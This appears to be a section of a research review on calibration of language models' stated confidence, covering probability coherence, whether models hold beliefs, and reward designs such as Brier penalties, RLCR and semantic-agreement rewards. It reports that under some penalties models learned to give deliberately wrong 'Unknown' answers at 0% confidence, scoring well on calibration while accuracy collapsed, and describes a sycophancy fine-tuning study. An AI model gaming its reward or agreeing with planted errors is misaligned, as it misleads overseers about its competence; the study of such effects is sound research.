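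*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the conjunction test. Seven recent models read short records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and gave probabilities in separate conversations. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, and a 90% chance that a report is true if the source is careful and 50% if not. These answers imply a 74% chance that the report is true ($0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5$). If the model gives 80% when asked directly, that answer is 0.34 higher in log-odds than its other answers imply. The table gives the average size of this gap, the average signed gap (positive when the direct answer is higher), and the direct answer's average distance from the true probability.

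| Model | Size of gap | Direction | Distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 0.50 |

Even for the most coherent models, the error was three or four times as large as the inconsistency among their own probabilities. Coherent probabilities can therefore be wrong, as they would be if a model multiplied three inflated figures. Part of the error comes from the questions, because some records used words such as "usually", which each model had to convert into a number.

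Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, but much of Gemini's persisted. Longer reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer, compared with about 400 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

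Some questions asked about claims that were true only if all their parts were true. If a model inflated only its final figure, its direct answer should be lower than the figure calculated from its answers about the parts, as 25% is lower than 34%. Gemini's direct answers were lower by 0.32 in log-odds on the questions with verbal descriptions. Haiku's were higher by 0.22 on the questions that gave every number, as if it overestimated combinations. Neither result identifies a cause, because Potash didn't measure how each model distorts single claims. The models also worked from records in the prompt rather than judging their own knowledge.

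A model can state incoherent probabilities even when its internal representations contain better information. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted probabilities from these representations while requiring them to obey the rules of probability. The results were more accurate than the probabilities the models gave in text, and the paper suggests that writing the judgment out may lose information. The gain in accuracy is evidence for this, but the coherence of the extracted probabilities is not, because the method imposed it.

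### Whether "belief" is the right word

A model that has a sound estimate but gives an inflated report does not necessarily believe one thing and say another, because its estimate may not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the standard of correctness for belief is truth, so a false belief is defective. During text prediction, a token probability is instead wrong if it misjudges the next word, even when the text is false.

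Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like if it is accurate on questions the model should be able to answer correctly, coherent across related sentences, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. They treat each condition as a matter of degree. Miao and Ungar's probe found a direction that meets the accuracy condition, but their experiments steered along a different direction, the one for stated confidence, so they don't show that the model uses the accurate one. The readiness to commit that Kumaran describes appears to influence what the model does, but is only weakly related to whether the answer is right.

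Tran argues more broadly that a model's various signals can't all measure one underlying confidence, because they respond to different things. On the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, one further message from the user lowered the ECE of stated confidence, raised that of token probabilities and left that of P(True) almost unchanged. Tran's conclusion is too strong, because signals can measure the same quantity with different errors. But the result does mean that a researcher can't treat one signal as the model's real confidence and every departure from it as a distorted report.

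Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that current techniques may not measure these degrees of belief even if they exist. "Estimate" is a safer word for what these tests look for, because it requires only that the model contains information that predicts whether its answer is right and could affect what it says. A developer can use this information even if the model never does, by showing users the probe's figure instead of the model's own.

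## Changing the reward to see whether confidence follows

The most direct way to test a suspected cause of miscalibration is to change it and train the model again. A researcher trains two copies of one model on the same questions with the same algorithm, but changes one part of the reward for one copy. Any difference in confidence between the copies must then come from that change or from chance variation between training runs. Comparing training stages or auditing a reward model cannot isolate a cause's effect on confidence as well.

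Whether changing the reward reveals the cause of overconfidence depends on the change. If confidence falls after the researcher removes a bonus for assured wording, the bonus was contributing to it. Most published experiments instead add a penalty for miscalibration, which doesn't identify the cause because the penalty could reduce overconfidence from any source.

### Why a reward for correctness permits overstatement

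If the reward depends only on correctness, an answer with probability $p$ of being right receives an average reward of $p$, whatever confidence $c$ the model states.

The Brier penalty does depend on $c$. It is $(1-c)^2$ after a right answer and $c^2$ after a wrong one, so its average is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is the formula from the section on measurement. Only the $(c-p)^2$ term depends on $c$, so the average penalty is smallest when $c = p$, which makes the Brier score proper. Saying 95% when the true chance is 70% raises the average penalty by 0.0625.

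The other term, $p(1-p)$, causes trouble if the Brier penalty is the whole reward. It is 0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. The model would do best by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by subtracting the Brier penalty from the correctness reward. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its average reward is

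$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

An honest model earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as the correctness reward, an honest model earns $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. On such questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that models do learn to answer this way. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 3B reached 42% accuracy with a reward for correctness alone and 29% with the doubled penalty. On the hardest third of the questions, accuracy fell from 21% to 10%. With the Brier penalty alone, it fell below 0.1%, and some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The model trained on the Brier penalty alone had an ECE of 0.005, which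 would look excellent if accuracy were not reported.

### A graded series of rewards

The same study built eight rewards that differ in how heavily they penalize overstatement. Under seven of them, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. The eighth rewards only correctness, so the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it. The study trained three small models and removed the division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had identified as a source of overconfidence.

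In the table, the two cost columns apply the study's formulas to an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The last three columns give average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, after training. Qwen2.5 3B answered math problems. The other two answered questions from a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed. HotpotQA questions require facts from two different texts.

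| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +32 | +38 | +59 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18 | +33 | +39 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +4 | +21 | +9 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 | +2 | +14 | +9 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2 | +15 | −6 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 | +2 | +14 | +9 |
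| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4 | +16 | +2 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +1 | +18 | +2 |

Confidence followed the order of the rewards where the penalty was low. With no penalty, the models were overconfident by 32 to 59 points, and a small penalty removed much of that. Beyond Overconfidence-1, the order mostly disappeared, and Qwen3's overconfidence rose slightly. The study emphasizes that some rewards penalize overstatement less than understatement. But the rewards at the top of the table also penalize both only weakly, and all the models were overconfident before training. Much of the remaining overconfidence could therefore have been there before training and persisted because the penalty was too weak to remove it.

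The first row is more informative about cause. The correctness reward ignores stated confidence and involves no raters, yet average stated confidence rose during training in all seven combinations of model and question set. Gemma's went from 76% to 98%. One likely reason is that right answers tended to come with higher stated confidence before training, so rewarding right answers also made high confidence more common. Training may also have made each model give its most common confidence figure even more often.

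The seven rewards that penalize miscalibration usually reduce accuracy only slightly. For Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy stayed within about two points of the result with the correctness-only reward on three of four question sets. On the fourth, a set of difficult math problems, the hybrid reward lowered it from 42% to 26%. The rewards showed no clear order for Qwen3 on those problems, which the study attributes to badly formatted answers.

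The study tested each model on new questions from the set it had trained on, so it doesn't show whether the gains extend to other kinds of question. They may not, because calibration varied with difficulty. After training with correctness minus Brier, Qwen2.5 3B was overconfident by only 2 points on the math problems as a whole, but it was underconfident by 9 points on the easiest third and overconfident by 19 on the hardest third. A different mix of easy and hard problems would have made it look miscalibrated overall.

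### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues did test other kinds of question. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. In two thirds of these, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have to answer without enough information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

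| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets it halved the error without lowering accuracy, though the remaining ECE of 0.21 is still large. RLCR also improved discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets, compared with 0.50 (chance level) after training for correctness alone.

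The model trained for correctness alone had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, equal to its error rate, which means it stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The base model's stated confidence averaged at most 93%. This result fills a gap in the evidence on RLVR because the training started from a base model and used no rater's judgments. However, it doesn't show that RLVR makes a calibrated model overconfident, since the base model's stated confidence was already far too high.

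When Damani and colleagues trained on math problems instead, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on math and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects, compared with training for correctness alone. Its accuracy on the other subjects was 1.6 points lower. They also tried adding a short round of SFT before RLCR, using 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 discussed how uncertain an answer was. This lowered the ECE on other subjects further, to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

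Besides changing the reward, RLCR prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. To separate the two effects, the researchers added the analysis to the correctness-trained model and removed it from the RLCR model. The table gives the ECE on HotpotQA.

| | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| RLCR reward | 0.09 | 0.03 |

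Changing the reward accounted for most of the reduction in error. The analysis removes 0.03 of the error under the old reward and 0.06 under the new one, so its share of the reduction depends on which change is made first. Answers average 249 tokens with the analysis and 113 without it.

### Rewarding confident words on purpose

A researcher can also add a suspected cause and see whether overconfidence appears. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it, and earned 0.2 for hedging. Words that expressed certainty earned up to 0.5 more. A control version received ordinary SFT on trivia questions with correct answers.

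Sycophancy training did not significantly change calibration. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the ECE was 0.097 before training, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 after sycophancy training. Differences that small arise easily by chance (p = 0.38 against the starting model and 0.41 against the control). Accuracy also hardly changed, falling from 55.6% to 54.9%. Sahoo describes the change in ECE as a consistent directional decline in calibration, but the data are equally compatible with no effect.

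The experiment provides little evidence about whether rewarding confident wording makes a model use more of it, because it measured only the probability of the answer letter, which can stay the same when the wording changes. The training may also have been too weak, since the starting model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Each ECE had an uncertainty of about ±0.03, so the test could have missed a real increase of 0.01 or 0.02. The rewards for agreement and certainty also changed together, so even a clear result would not have shown which one caused it.

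*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* provides better evidence that rewarding confidence raises stated confidence. In that paper, a reward model biased toward high stated confidence pushed it to nearly 100%. This shows only that such a reward can cause overconfidence. Whether it did so in a particular commercial model depends on that model's own reward.

### Rewarding agreement among sampled answers

The rewards so far act on a confidence figure the model states. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, instead tried to change how the model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same question. During training, the model gives eight answers to each question, and a judge groups them by meaning. The reward is higher for a right answer if the other answers agree with it, and for a wrong answer if they don't.

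Suppose five of the eight answers are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney". Each "Canberra" agrees with four of the other seven answers, so it earns 4/7, or 0.57, on top of the 1 point for being right. Each "Sydney" differs from five of the other seven, so it earns 5/7, or 0.71. If the three wrong answers had all been different, each would have earned a full point. Rewarding wrong answers for differing from the others discourages the model from repeating one mistake so consistently that it looks certain.

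Yu and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the source texts, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions. They calculated confidence from how much 16 sampled answers varied in meaning. The table gives the ECE before training, after training on correctness alone, and after training with the semantic reward. Results for the three other sets are averaged.

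| Model | HotpotQA, start | HotpotQA, correctness | HotpotQA, semantic | Other sets, start | Other sets, correctness | Other sets, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.257 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.162 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.109 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.141 |

The gain carried over to the other three sets for every model, although it was small for Llama. Averaged over the four sets, accuracy was within 2 points of the accuracy from training for correctness alone. The largest loss was on HotpotQA, where Llama reached 27.0% instead of 30.8%. The correctness reward is still necessary. Training Llama on the agreement reward alone reduced its accuracy to about 3%, because a model that is usually wrong can earn that reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

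Training for correctness alone raised Llama's error on the other sets from 0.132 to 0.162, while accuracy there stayed at about 49%. This is a modest sign of sharpening without a rater, but Qwen2.5 showed no such change.

The semantic reward is not a proper scoring rule. If a question has only two possible answers and the first has a 60% chance of being right, the agreement reward is the same on average for both, however the model divides its samples between them. The correctness reward therefore still pushes the model toward giving the first answer every time. The improvement must come from questions with many possible wrong answers, over which the model can spread its mistakes.

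### Confidence figures that a model never tries

A reward can only reinforce what the model produces during training. Wang and colleagues prove what this implies for stated confidence. Suppose a model states the figure $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that this figure earns $u_i$ on average, and that the average over all figures is $J$. The strength with which training pushes the model toward $c_i$ is then

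$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training gives almost no push toward a confidence figure that the model rarely states, even if that figure would score well. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98% of its attempts and 40% in the other 2%. Under the Brier penalty, the push toward 40% is 0.006. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 13 times as strong. In a group of eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that the model never states 40%, which leaves no example of it to reinforce.

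Real models are close to this situation because they rarely state confidence below 50%. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39% lower on one set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. A round of SFT before reinforcement learning widens the range of stated confidence. The model makes 50 attempts at each question, and the target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the overall success rate and the result of that attempt. Most of these targets are at or near 0% or 100%, so the researchers choose equal numbers of examples for each confidence level. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

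| Training | Math accuracy | Math ECE | Other subjects, accuracy | Other subjects, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.47 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.32 | 43.9% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| SFT on varied figures | 58.5% | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.25 |
| SFT on varied figures, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.18 |

All the training questions were in math, so the last column shows that the gain extends to other subjects. The remaining error of 0.18 is again about twice the error on familiar questions. Adding the SFT round did not reduce accuracy. It also lowered the error on both groups of questions when followed by training with each of four other calibration rewards.

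The narrow range of confidence figures limits RLCR but doesn't stop it from working. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but in their final tests on math it was 0.82, up from 0.72 for the original model. A narrow range also makes failed experiments harder to interpret. If confidence stays high after a researcher changes the reward, the reward may have been irrelevant, or the model may never have produced the lower figures that the new reward favors. Checking the range of figures in the training samples would show which is more likely.

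### Why a successful repair does not identify the cause

RLCR penalizes the gap between a model's stated confidence and whether its answers are correct. The penalty is the same whether the model became overconfident because raters rewarded bold wording, because training sharpened its answers, or because it learned false facts. RLCR's success therefore shows that training can correct stated confidence, but it doesn't identify the cause of the overconfidence.

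After training, a developer can rescale a model's stated confidence, for example by replacing every "95%" with "70%", regardless of what produced the 95%. Sahoo applied a more flexible version of this correction to all three models in the sycophancy experiment, fitting it on 200 questions and testing it on 800. The expected calibration error fell by 40% for the starting model, 64% for the control and about 61% for the sycophantic model. The remaining error was 0.060 for the starting model, 0.037 for the control and 0.042 for the sycophantic model. Sahoo suggests that the sycophantic model's remaining error is lasting damage from its reward, but the starting model had more error left and never received that reward.

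Damani and colleagues made a similar comparison by leaving the correctness-trained model unchanged and training a second model to predict which of the first model's answers were right. The second model's predictions had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for RLCR. Using a separate model to estimate confidence thus worked nearly as well as changing the reward, although it left the causes of the original miscalibration in place.

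An experiment gives stronger evidence about cause when the researcher changes one suspected influence and predicts which signals will respond. If the model sounds too sure because raters favored assured wording, removing that preference from the reward should lower stated confidence and leave sampled confidence unchanged. If both fall, the new reward has also had some other effect. The researcher also needs a control copy that gets the same amount of further training with the old reward, since extra training can change confidence by itself.

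### An invented case

In an invented example, a model is right 64% of the time but states 90% confidence on average, so it is overconfident by 26 points. A researcher first shows the model its answers as if a user had written them, and stated confidence falls to 80%. The researcher then retrains the model with a reward that gives hedged, plain and emphatic versions of an answer the same score. Stated confidence falls to 68%, while accuracy stays at 64%. Sampled confidence is also 68%, so the remaining 4 points of overconfidence match the gap between sampled confidence and accuracy.

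Suppose the researcher had retrained the model first. Its stated confidence might have fallen from 90% to 74%. Presenting the answers as a user's might then have lowered it to the same 68%.

| Order of the steps | Removed by showing the answer as a user's | Removed by the new reward | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn first | 10 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| New reward first | 6 points | 16 points | 4 points |

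The effects overlap by 4 points, possibly because the old reward taught the model to sound especially sure of answers in its own turn. Either step would then remove that extra confidence. Neither order of the steps gives the true shares, so the researcher should report ranges of 6 to 10 points for the chat format and 12 to 16 for the reward. Testing each step only on the original model would be misleading, because the separate effects of 10 and 16 points add up to the whole 26-point gap and would seem to leave nothing for sharpening to explain.

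To reduce the miscalibration that comes from the chat format, the developer would need to change how the application asks for confidence. Reducing the reward's share would take new preference data or a reward model that ignores assured wording. If the last 4 points come from sharpening, the developer could try SFT after the reinforcement learning or a reward that acts on sampled answers. The sharpening diagnosis is the least certain of the three because it rests on a match between two numbers rather than an intervention, and false facts that the model repeats consistently would also raise sampled confidence.

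Rescaling could close the whole gap at once, but the developer would have to redo it whenever one of the causes changed. Suppose the model states 90% every time and the developer corrects this to 64% with a fixed shift in log-odds. If the developer later fixes the reward and the model starts saying 74%, the old correction would lower that to 36%, which is 28 points too low.
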